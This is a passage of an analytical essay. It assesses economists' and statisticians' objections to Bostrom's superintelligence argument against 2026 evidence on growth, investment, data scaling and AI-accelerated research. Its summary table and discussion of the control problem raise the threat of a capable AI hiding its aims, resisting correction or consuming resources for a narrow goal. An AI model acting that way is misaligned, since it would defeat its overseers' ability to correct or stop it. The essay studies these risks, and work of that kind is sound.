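Nordhaus took the danger from superintelligent machines seriously. He argued that rivals would soon copy whoever built the first one, as they had copied machine guns and nuclear weapons, and that the machines themselves might become adversaries. He called it "super-naïve" to rely on Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots may not harm people, since a single unethical designer could leave it out. He expected at least one human occupation, defence, to survive, because the United States already spent about 5% of output on it and might spend much more against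 such enemies.

This puts Nordhaus closer to Bostrom than his conclusion suggests. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about timing, and his evidence on timing was the part of the article most vulnerable to unexpected developments.

### Tasks that machines cannot speed up

In October 2017 three other growth economists, Aghion, Jones and Jones, examined the same question at the level of individual tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began more than 200 years ago. They combine this view with Baumol's cost disease and argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

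In their model, output requires many different tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so doing more of one task makes up only poorly for doing less of another. Workers perform each task until it is automated, and then capital performs it.

They simulated an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining human tasks every year. Machines end up doing almost everything, yet growth stays steady and capital's share of income levels off at about one third. Automated products become so cheap that people spend relatively little on them, and workers earn two thirds of all income from the few tasks left to them. This result holds only if automation is slow enough relative to investment. If it is too fast, capital's share can rise to 100%.

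Automation can occur without a rising capital share, which weakens Nordhaus's third test. An economy could automate 99% of its tasks and still fail the test.

Bottlenecks also allow much faster growth than the word suggests. If machines did 90% of tasks at no cost and all workers moved to the other 10%, output would rise tenfold if the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, and a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 26% a year, which would meet Nordhaus's definition of a singularity until the gains ran out.

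Aghion and colleagues also cover the case Nordhaus had set aside, in which machines automate research. They distinguish a growth rate that rises without limit, as in his simulation, from output that becomes infinite at a finite date. If machines do all the research, the second can follow from

growth of knowledge per year = capital × (existing knowledge)^φ

where φ measures how far past discoveries help with new ones. If φ is positive, knowledge feeds on itself fast enough to reach infinity at a finite date. Partial automation can be enough as well, if capital can replace labour more easily than in their main model.

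They then give reasons to doubt that this would happen:

- **Missing tasks.** AI may never be able to do some essential part of research or production.
- **Harder discoveries.** People may have made the easiest discoveries first. Evidence that research is becoming harder suggests a low φ, and if φ is zero or negative, there is no explosion even with full automation. An AI may be a better fisherman, as they put it, but it does not change what is in the pond.
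- **Natural laws.** Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient a power plant can be. A superintelligence would have to obey them too.

They point out that economic growth did not rise during this enormous improvement in computing. That is the best evidence for their view, because an essential input became vastly cheaper while the rest of the economy held growth back. However, the evidence comes from computers that could do only a few tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 also suggest that many ideas were still left to find in at least one field, although proving a conjecture needs no factory, building permit or clinical trial.

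### The scoreboard in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has taken up Nordhaus's proposal of a running scoreboard. Its *Transformation Tracker* follows twelve indicators for the United States and rates how strongly each points to explosive growth. It includes three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The lab dropped his other three tests. It found the elasticity too hard to estimate promptly and consistently, and it has no regularly updated figures for hidden productivity, though it plans to add some. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because nobody can be sure which way it would move. Companies might build up a lot of capital before automation pays off, but eventually each machine would produce more, and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equations support this, since output per machine rises every year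 near the singularity, and the ratio levels off even if one adjusts capital for quality.

These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence for explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
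| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share along the supply chain, in electronics and in the highest-scoring industry; primary energy use |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Total factor productivity, one of the neutral indicators, is output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The two supply-chain indicators measure the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital at every stage. Both would approach 100% if machines could make more machines without human help. Neither is rising.

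The lab compares each indicator with its range of variation before 2020 but holds the earlier trend flat from 2010 onwards, so a series that simply keeps rising as it did before drifts into the higher categories. According to the lab's notes, both indicators rated "strong" continue their historical upward trends. Nordhaus had already found these two trends, and neither shows a break attributable to recent AI.

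Real interest rates are more informative about the future, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which pushes rates up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, an earlier version of the same scoreboard, rated them neutral, and the rating has since moved to mild. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates without anyone expecting a singularity.

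### Productivity and pay since the tracker's update

Almost a decade of new data has barely changed the date at which capital's share of output would reach 80% on Nordhaus's trend. Labour's share of output in American business fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), in a series that begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The other 47.2% is capital's share as Nordhaus measured it. If it rose by his 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, in the mid-2090s.

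In the rough calculation with Nordhaus's equations, growth is close to 8% a year by the time capital's share reaches 47%. Actual growth is far lower, so either machines are improving much more slowly than the 10% a year he assumed, or capital's share has risen largely for other reasons.

US productivity growth has picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports a revision to 2.4%, with growth at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter alone. The yearly figure is the better guide because quarterly figures vary a great deal. It is well above the average of 1.6% a year since 2007 and about equal to the 2.3% of 1947 to 2007. Both averages come from *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025),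 an essay by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

Economists disagree about how much of this comes from AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI in the revised national data in March 2026. Earlier, Imas had found gains only in studies of particular firms and tasks. In February 2026, a Stanford expert declared a productivity "liftoff", according to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The argument rests on the J-curve, the idea that a new technology first lowers measured productivity, because firms spend time learning to use it, and later raises it.

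Economists at the Federal Reserve were more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far, because the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They report that most firms still make little or no use of AI, but they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and likewise found adoption "widespread but shallow", with measured gains smaller than executives believed.

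The timing favours the cautious reading, since a technology cannot have caused an improvement that came before it. But adoption is shallow, so the national figures are a poor guide to what AI could do if firms used it fully. Jason Furman, interviewed by 冯 (2026) for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, guessed that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large gains. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, less than a tenth of a point a year. He expected future productivity growth of about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

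All these figures may miss AI output that GDP leaves out. Varian was concerned about this kind of hidden gain, and nobody yet has a reliable way to track it from month to month.

### A building boom with imported parts

AI shows up most clearly in investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That already exceeds the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that the total for 2025 to 2032 could reach $10.3 trillion, a larger share of the economy than the railways or highways took.

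Furman estimated in November 2026 that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He took the spending above its earlier trend, about 1.3% of GDP, and ran it through the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. The effect was small because about three quarters of that spending went on imports, which add to another country's output, and because higher interest rates held back other investment. Share prices also rose with the boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend. He estimated that the building boom and the rise in share prices together had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

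These figures measure demand, the money people spend on building and buying things, and would be much the same if companies spent as much on building something else. Furman left out whatever the data centres help people produce, so his question was narrower than Nordhaus's. He saw signs of higher productivity from AI but called them "debatable and not large". He also stressed that his estimate came from a single model. A building boom can end without a singularity, and Furman's model suggests that if this one did, and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year.

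The composition of investment fits Nordhaus's fifth test better. Between 2023–24 and 2026, private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP, while information capital rose sharply. If this lasts, information capital will dominate the capital stock sooner than his extrapolation implied. He would still want to see it produce faster growth in output, since a large stock of chips without that growth is what one would expect if the elasticity were below one, or if companies had built too much.

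Investors are betting on faster growth than the past data show. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and a forecast that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending makes sense if the firms expect a possible boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Nordhaus's tests lack this kind of evidence, which reflects what people with money at stake expect. But investors in railways and telecommunications also had money at stake, and many of them lost it. Even if the firms are right about AI, the boom would be in one sector, and how far its gains spread would depend on how easily the rest of the economy can use AI in place of other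 inputs.

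## Statisticians on data, prediction and uncertainty

A program that learns needs data as well as computers and labour, but Nordhaus's equations don't include data as a separate input. Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in April and May 2016 and thought data was a major omission there too. Lawrence had never seen himself as an AI researcher, but the public had begun to call machine learning AI, so people were reading the book as one about his field.

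### Lawrence on intelligence

Lawrence complained that Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming people at everything but never defines intelligence. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom does say roughly what he means by it, but he gives no way to measure it. Lawrence used precision engineering to show why that matters. Machinists once cut every screw thread by hand. Then they built machines that made more precise tools, which made more precise machines, and the results soon surpassed handwork. Precision did not keep improving without limit, because each gain was harder than the last and no lathe can remove a single atom. Engineers know how close they are to that limit because they can measure precision, but nobody can do the same for intelligence.

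Lawrence expected self-improving machines to level off too, but he tended to agree with Bostrom that this would happen far above human level. He only doubted that the results would be unimaginable. Machines already forecast the weather much better than people can, and people still understand what those machines do.

His own definition of intelligence was the use of information to make decisions that save energy. Two readers, one of them Rob Bensinger of MIRI, told him that this was sloppy, and he added that the decisions must serve a given task. Otherwise, the most intelligent machine would be one that switched itself off. Under the revised definition, a machine can be intelligent whatever its task is, which comes close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

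The correction weakens another of Lawrence's objections, that a machine with one simplistic final goal would not be a superintelligence because even the simplest human balances several conflicting goals and adjusts them as the world changes. If the task is given, a machine that turns everything into paperclips very efficiently counts as intelligent. Lawrence was more convincing about the systems he knew. Most of them minimised some measure of error on a narrow task, such as sorting images, and he did not think this resembled a final goal.

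Lawrence also compared how fast people and computers think with how fast they communicate. A computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a ratio of 10. For a person, he assumed 10¹⁵ operations and 100 bits, a ratio of 10¹³. People therefore do a great deal of thinking that they never share, much of it about what other people are thinking. He suspected that some human abilities exist only because of this bottleneck, in which case a machine without it might never beat people at everything. Even if he is right, a machine could be dangerous without matching every human ability. On his figures, machines could also share what they learn ten million times as fast as people do, which would be a large advantage in a conflict.

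### How far ahead anyone can predict

Lawrence's most statistical objection was that small errors in a forecast grow, so beyond some point more computing power hardly helps. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its original size. The forecast is then good for about 20 days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would add only another 20 days.

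This limits any intelligence, but a machine that competes with people only needs to predict better than they do. Chess programs beat every human player even though they cannot calculate most games to the end.

Lawrence thought an intelligent system would respond to uncertainty by waiting. He cited the Greek sceptic Aenesidemus, who recommended suspending judgment, and pointed out that the mathematics of control under uncertainty leads to a similar conclusion. How long to wait depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake would do. Bostrom's paperclip machine instead keeps recounting its paperclips, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Lawrence objected that Bostrom had misapplied Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice never to give a hypothesis a prior probability of zero.

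Bostrom's probability theory is sound, because a probability that starts above zero stays above zero unless the evidence completely rules the hypothesis out. The disagreement is really about costs. The machine should make another check if

probability of failure × value of the goal > cost of the check

If the probability of failure is one in a billion, a machine that counts the loss from another check as more than a billionth of the goal's value will stop checking. A machine that values only its paperclips may count using up the world's resources as no loss, so it will keep checking. Bostrom worried about a machine whose designers had left out such losses, while Lawrence described how a well-designed system would behave.

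Because of this uncertainty, Lawrence also doubted that people could prepare for superintelligence in much detail. In 1865, Jules Verne correctly imagined that Americans would be the first to reach the Moon, but he imagined them being fired from a giant gun. Lawrence compared AI research to the voyage of Columbus, who set out for Asia and never realised that he had found another continent. He therefore thought that funders could not simply choose one destination and block another. He still wanted research to be regulated, but he wanted regulators to work closely with researchers.

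### The statistician who recommended the book

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, wrote in *Superintelligence review* (2014) that no reliable timelines existed and that it was hard even to say whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic date. He nevertheless thought Bostrom's book might turn out to be the most important alarm since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides. He admired Bostrom for following almost every prediction with a reason why it might be wrong.

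As Thaler's case showed, uncertainty about the date is no reason to wait. Even if superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2200, there is about a 12% chance that it arrives before 2050. The example of Verne's gun is a good reason to avoid research that depends on one particular design, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends IV*, guessed that probably no more than ten researchers were working seriously on the control problem. When a reader of his review asked whether it might be wise to build many different superintelligences at once, he answered that this sounded terribly dangerous. Hanson, by contrast, expected competition between machines to limit the harm any one could do.

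Häggström took Hanson's doubts about a fast takeoff seriously and gave space to other critics. In October 2013 he published a guest post in which the mathematician David Sumpter called the intelligence explosion nonsense, and he replied the next day (Häggström, 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends index*). He later wrote a book about dangers that scientific progress may cause or help to prevent. Bergström reviewed it for a Swedish philosophy journal (Bergström, 2016, *Here Be Dragons*).

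### What other statisticians wrote

Other academic statisticians wrote very little about *Superintelligence*. Most of the closest work covers related subjects or predates the book, so it cannot show what the profession thought of Bostrom's argument.

Michael I. Jordan, a leading expert on machine learning and statistics at Berkeley, told Gomes (2014) in the interview *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* that talk of the singularity entertained him the way science fiction did and had no influence on his academic work. He was more concerned about predictions made without error bars. Even 30 yes-or-no facts about a person allow about a billion combinations, and a database with millions of facts about each person allows so many that some will fit any outcome by chance.

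Jordan compared this with building thousands of bridges without any engineering science. He expected that disappointment would set off a "big-data winter" within two to five years, in which researchers would struggle to get funding. Investment in machine learning grew instead. Jordan was unhappy with how the interview presented him. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a mailing-list message, quotes his protest that he did not think big data was a delusion.

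Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, made fun of the idea four years before Bostrom's book. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that the singularity had already happened, is called the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He described markets and bureaucracies as its vast, inhuman information-processing systems, which were always expanding although they were not even intelligent. The joke makes the serious point that a system can have a drive for resources without having a mind.

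The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Robert came closest when they discussed the doomsday argument, the reasoning behind Bousso's bet. In *Not Only Defended But Also Applied* (2013), they examine it and several other cases to see why some people have found Bayesian statistics absurd.

### Who answered Bostrom's survey

Bostrom's book includes a survey of experts on when machines will match people, a kind of evidence that statisticians are trained to criticise. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that such surveys were Bostrom's main source of data on timing, and then conducted his own. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replies that the book owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, not to its predictions about timing. That is true, but the timing affects how urgent the danger is.

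Müller and Bostrom carried out the survey in 2012 and 2013 and describe it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be. For each group, the table gives the median year by which respondents saw an even chance of such a machine, and the average probability they gave to an existential catastrophe.

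| Group | Invited | Answered | Even chance by | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom recruited the first two groups from conferences they had organised or hosted, and those groups gave 115 of the 170 answers. The people from the general-intelligence conferences, who wanted the field to pursue human-level AI directly, gave 42% of all the answers. The overall median was the same as theirs, although every other group's median was 2048 or later. They also thought a catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did.

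The most-cited authors are the best group to rely on, and MIRI quoted their figures against Edge's critics. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and about half of those expected even odds by 2050 or earlier. Based on the survey alone, the share of the whole group who expected even odds by then could be anywhere from about 15%, if everyone who did not reply would have named a later year, to about 86%, if none of them would have.

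Müller and Bostrom knew sceptics might be less willing to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom therefore picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, and three answered. Two were from the group of most-cited authors and expected human-level machines earlier than that group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference group, expected them later than its median. Müller and Bostrom reported no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted the sample was too small for confidence.

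The medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed. For a 50% chance, the median was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some people named years centuries away. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075 and the mean was 2183. Müller and Bostrom left out the 28 people who thought the probability would never reach 90%. If "never" counted as later than any date, the median would fall about 60% of the way through the list of dates, from earliest to latest, and so would be later than 2075.

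The survey is still of some use. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to learn what experts thought, not to produce well-founded predictions. Even in the worst case, about 15 of the 100 most-cited authors put the odds of human-level AI by 2050 at one half or better. This shows that some serious researchers held this view, but not that most did.

The survey also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Respondents could choose several, and 48% chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote in a comment collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that big data, together with more computing power and better sensors, seemed to be speeding up the field.

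### Lawrence on data

Lawrence thought recent successes came from more computing power and more data. Neural networks had performed poorly with the data available in the 1990s. By 2016 companies had collected far more, much of it about their own customers, and similar methods worked. He found it ironic that Bostrom had ignored the causes of the progress everyone was talking about.

This led Lawrence to worry about a different danger, that a machine with enough records of what people have done can predict what they will do next without being more intelligent than they are. He had heard IBM say at a conference that it had gained access to the records of more than 100 million patients by buying companies. He wanted better rules on who may use such data, and he feared that talk of Armageddon would distract people from making them.

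But data can also support Bostrom's case, since he expected a machine that could read the whole internet to improve quickly for a time. Whether data slows or speeds up an intelligence explosion depends on how much a machine can learn without collecting more.

### Benthall's Bayesian agent

Sebastian Benthall of Berkeley's School of Information tried to answer that question. He was not in a statistics department, but his argument is about statistical inference. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2015), which he made public in February 2017, argues that a system cannot become much better at prediction just by rewriting its own code. Manipulating people, breaking into computers and designing better machines all require prediction, so a limit on prediction would restrict them too.

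He used Bayes' theorem to model a system that predicts as well as possible:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the system receives the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. The result, P(H|D), is the probability the system should assign to the hypothesis after receiving the data.

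Suppose that a system wants to know whether a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60% or does nothing, and considers both equally likely. Of 20 patients who took the drug, 12 recovered. That result is 1.5 times as likely if the drug works, so the right answer is a probability of 60%. Benthall identified four ways for a system to predict better:

- **Accuracy.** If the system has been using a poor approximation and gets 75%, it can correct its code until it gets 60%. After that there is nothing left to correct.
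- **Speed.** Better code gets to 60% sooner, but only until the hardware is working at its limit.
- **The prior.** If the system had started at 90% instead of 50%, it would end at 93%. But only evidence could show that 90% was a better starting point, and the calculation already uses all the evidence there is. Benthall concluded that no system can intelligently change its own prior.
- **Data.** With 120 recoveries among 200 patients, the probability rises to 98%. The system cannot get those extra records by thinking.

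Further improvement eventually becomes infinitely difficult for the first three, but the difficulty for data is unknown because it depends on the system's surroundings. Benthall concluded that an intelligence explosion through software alone was very unlikely, and that people should worry more about who controls data and computing hardware.

### Where the conclusion fails

The limits in this model are real, but Benthall did not show that existing systems are close to them. The drug example has only two hypotheses. If 50 yes-or-no factors might matter, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take a computer 13 days to check at a billion per second. With 80 factors, it would take 38 million years. Every practical system therefore uses approximations, and better ones could greatly improve its predictions without any new data.

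The claim about priors is true mostly by definition. A neural network's design acts much like a prior because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Engineers try many designs and keep those that predict best on held-out data. A strict Bayesian would say that the engineers started with a broader prior covering all the designs and then updated it. Under either description, a machine could also test designs and keep the ones that predict best.

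Nor does a system have to rely on software alone. Bostrom assumed that a project could buy hardware and collect information, and Benthall admitted that his argument was not decisive for this reason. He thought that rising costs would probably slow such a system down, and a small model shows when he would be right. Suppose that accuracy grows with the square root of the amount of data, as it does when someone estimates an average:

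accuracy = √data

If the system collects data at a rate proportional to its accuracy, its accuracy rises by the same amount every month, so there is no explosion. If it collects data in proportion to the square of its accuracy, perhaps because better predictions earn money that pays for more sensors, its accuracy grows exponentially. If the rate rises faster than that, accuracy would become infinite at a finite date if nothing else stopped it. Benthall's theorem does not determine which of these cases applies.

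Some problems can be solved without data from the world. AlphaGo Zero could learn Go from games against itself because the rules contain everything a player needs.

### How much data buys

Researchers have since measured how performance depends on data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

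error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A and B are constants.

This supports Lawrence's view that progress came from computing power and data, and it makes Benthall's limit precise. A bigger model reduces only the middle term. To halve the last term, developers need about 12 times as much text. Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and found DeepMind's error bars implausibly narrow, so Jordan's complaint about error bars evidently still applied. The refit gave an exponent of about 0.37 for data, which means that halving the last term takes about seven times as much text.

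Text is also running short. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable, human-written public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Under the two versions of the formula, increasing the training data from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would reduce the part of the error that comes from limited data by roughly 60%.

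But a child hears only about 100 million words by early adolescence, perhaps a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on. Children also learn from seeing and touching things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much better learning methods are possible. In 2025 researchers at Stanford trained models on only 200 million tokens but with plenty of computing power. They limited how much the models memorised the text and combined several models' predictions, and did as well as a standard method would have done with about five times as much data. Better software can therefore replace some data, which is hard to reconcile with Benthall's claim that improving software offers little.

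### Practice without new observations

Developers also train models on text that other models have written, and rare words can disappear by chance in the process. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a new model is trained only on 1,000 words written by the last one. There is a 37% chance that the word does not appear in that sample. If it doesn't, later models trained only on their predecessors' text will never learn it. After enough rounds, the rarer parts of the language are gone. Mixing in the original human text largely prevents this.

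Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, has been more powerful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 16% to 71% this way. During this training the model saw only whether its answers were right, not worked solutions by people. But the same year, researchers at Tsinghua University found that when they let models try each problem many times, the versions without this training eventually solved as many problems as the trained ones, or more. The training seemed to make existing abilities more reliable rather than add new ones.

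Nobody had written down the proofs of 2026 for a model to copy, so such a limit, if it exists, is not set by what people already know. Computers can automatically check many programs, as they can proofs, and much of the work of improving AI is programming. For these tasks, Benthall's argument gives little reason to rule out rapid self-improvement.

The objection that even a very capable machine would still need data is much stronger for questions about the physical world. A model can suggest a thousand new drugs and choose the most informative trial for each, and both would save time. But if it has records of only 20 patients and needs 200, someone still has to treat the other 180 and wait to see how many recover.

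## Which objections recurred and how they have fared

One recurring objection was that some limit outside the machine will slow it down. Statisticians argued that a capable machine would still need data, growth economists argued that some tasks would hold it back, and Krauss argued that it would need too much power. Five other objections recurred, and two of them need fuller treatment. The first is that people will stay in control, which Krauss claimed in his answer to Edge. The second is that present harms matter more. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) made this claim most clearly in another Edge answer, *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, where they worried that people trust machines with decisions the machines are not competent to make.

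In the table, an objection counts as answered if evidence or a good argument has defeated it, as partly borne out if events have supported part of it, and as open if neither has happened. Some objections contain two claims that have fared differently.

| Objection | Who raised it | Reply | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is far off | Rovelli, Dyson, Krauss, Hanson, Thaler, Nordhaus | Preparation may take as long as the wait | Answered if the wait is centuries, open if it is decades |
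| Progress will be gradual and shared | Hanson, Caplan | A short lead is enough if growth is fast | Partly borne out: the leading companies are close together, but progress has sped up |
| Intelligence is not one quantity | Hanson, Lawrence | A machine can be dangerous with only some abilities | Partly borne out: abilities are uneven, but one model learns many of them |
| Physical or data limits bind | Krauss, Gershenfeld, Benthall, Aghion and colleagues | The limits may lie far above human ability | Answered for energy, open for data from the physical world |
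| People will stay in control | Krauss, Hanson, Caplan | A capable machine may hide its aims or resist correction | Answered on whether makers determine behaviour, open on whether they can always stop it |
| Present harms matter more | Thaler, Lawrence, Kleinberg and Mullainathan | People can work on both | Partly borne out: the harms are real, but they do not show that the larger danger can wait |

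### What the critics had in common

Almost nobody in the three disciplines denied that a machine could surpass people. Rovelli, Smolin and Carroll reasoned that it was possible because brains are physical, and Hanson expected it to happen eventually. Caplan came closest to denying it, but his main reason was that nobody had yet observed such a thing.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction in which AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. Most of the critics of 2014 to 2017 agreed with Bostrom about the direction but thought he was wrong about the speed, or about how far one machine could surpass everyone else.

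Few of them examined the control problem, understandably, since someone who rejects an early step of an argument has little reason to discuss the last one. But the objection that superintelligence will arrive later or more slowly, rather than never, only allows more time to solve that problem. Wilczek discussed how bad incentives might arise, Hanson proposed liability insurance, and Nordhaus dismissed Asimov's law against harming people. Hardly anyone estimated how many years of research a solution would need.

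Bostrom's defenders often complained that critics had misdescribed the book. Brundage wrote in a 2015 review that such mischaracterizations "abound in the media", but he cited only two opinion pieces and gave no count. Both titles name Elon Musk, not Bostrom, so the pieces may be better evidence of how journalists received Musk's warnings than of how they received the book. The review shows that misdescriptions were easy to find in the press, but not how common they were there or in what scientists wrote.

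Scientists were more likely to ignore Bostrom's book than to misdescribe it. Many of the physicists on Edge never mentioned Bostrom, and Hanson, Lawrence and Häggström, who discussed his book, all engaged with what he had written. Smolin, however, wrongly supposed that the worry about superintelligence rested on Moore's law.

According to Brundage, a successful objection would also have to defend the "null hypothesis" that people need not take the future risks of AI seriously today. Bostrom had set out to refute this hypothesis, and Brundage thought he had succeeded, even though Hanson's, Grace's and Bengio's doubts about an intelligence explosion remained unresolved. Brundage thought the book would help people design less powerful systems well even if no single superintelligence ever came to dominate. By this standard, Hanson's objection to a local explosion was not enough on its own, because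 it removed only one route to disaster. Hanson also needed his separate argument for waiting, which depended on his forecast of centuries.

### Where the disciplines parted

Physicists argued from what nature permits. Physical laws can show that a machine is possible or limit its efficiency, and such results do not go out of date, but the laws cannot be used to predict when the machine will be built. Krauss based his figure of 120 years on an engineering trend and an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the estimate was badly wrong.

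Economists based their arguments on how innovations spread and how fast economies grow. This evidence covers centuries, but all of it comes from a world in which people did the thinking. Using it, economists did well at predicting competition between companies and the slow response of GDP, but poorly at predicting when machines would acquire particular abilities.

The statisticians started from data. Lawrence best explained why neural networks had begun to work, and Benthall identified a real limit on what a machine can infer. Their arguments apply less well to machines that improve by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

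Specialists in AI raised some of the same objections, so ignorance of the field does not explain them. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) collects passages from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers. In one of them, Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, objected that Good had treated intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". Norvig had spent an hour reading news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution. He was fairly sure that a machine that thought a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

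Norvig is probably right that a machine could not make peace in the Middle East, where the obstacle is getting people to agree. But it may still be very good at breaking into computers, and the danger depends on its particular abilities, not on its average ability.

Economists and people who work on AI still disagree. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. Recent results partly support each group. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they greatly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Even Todd, who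 was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

### Faster progress, still shared

Hanson and Caplan expected improvement to be gradual. The most direct test of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

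The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

A doubled pace is far short of an intelligence explosion, but it is evidence that the feedback loop Grace found so weak in 2014 is now strong enough to measure. Whether it also undermines Hanson's objection depends on whether Anthropic's rivals are speeding up too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

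### "If they don't, we sever it"

Krauss was not worried about losing control of thinking machines. Krauss argued roughly as follows:

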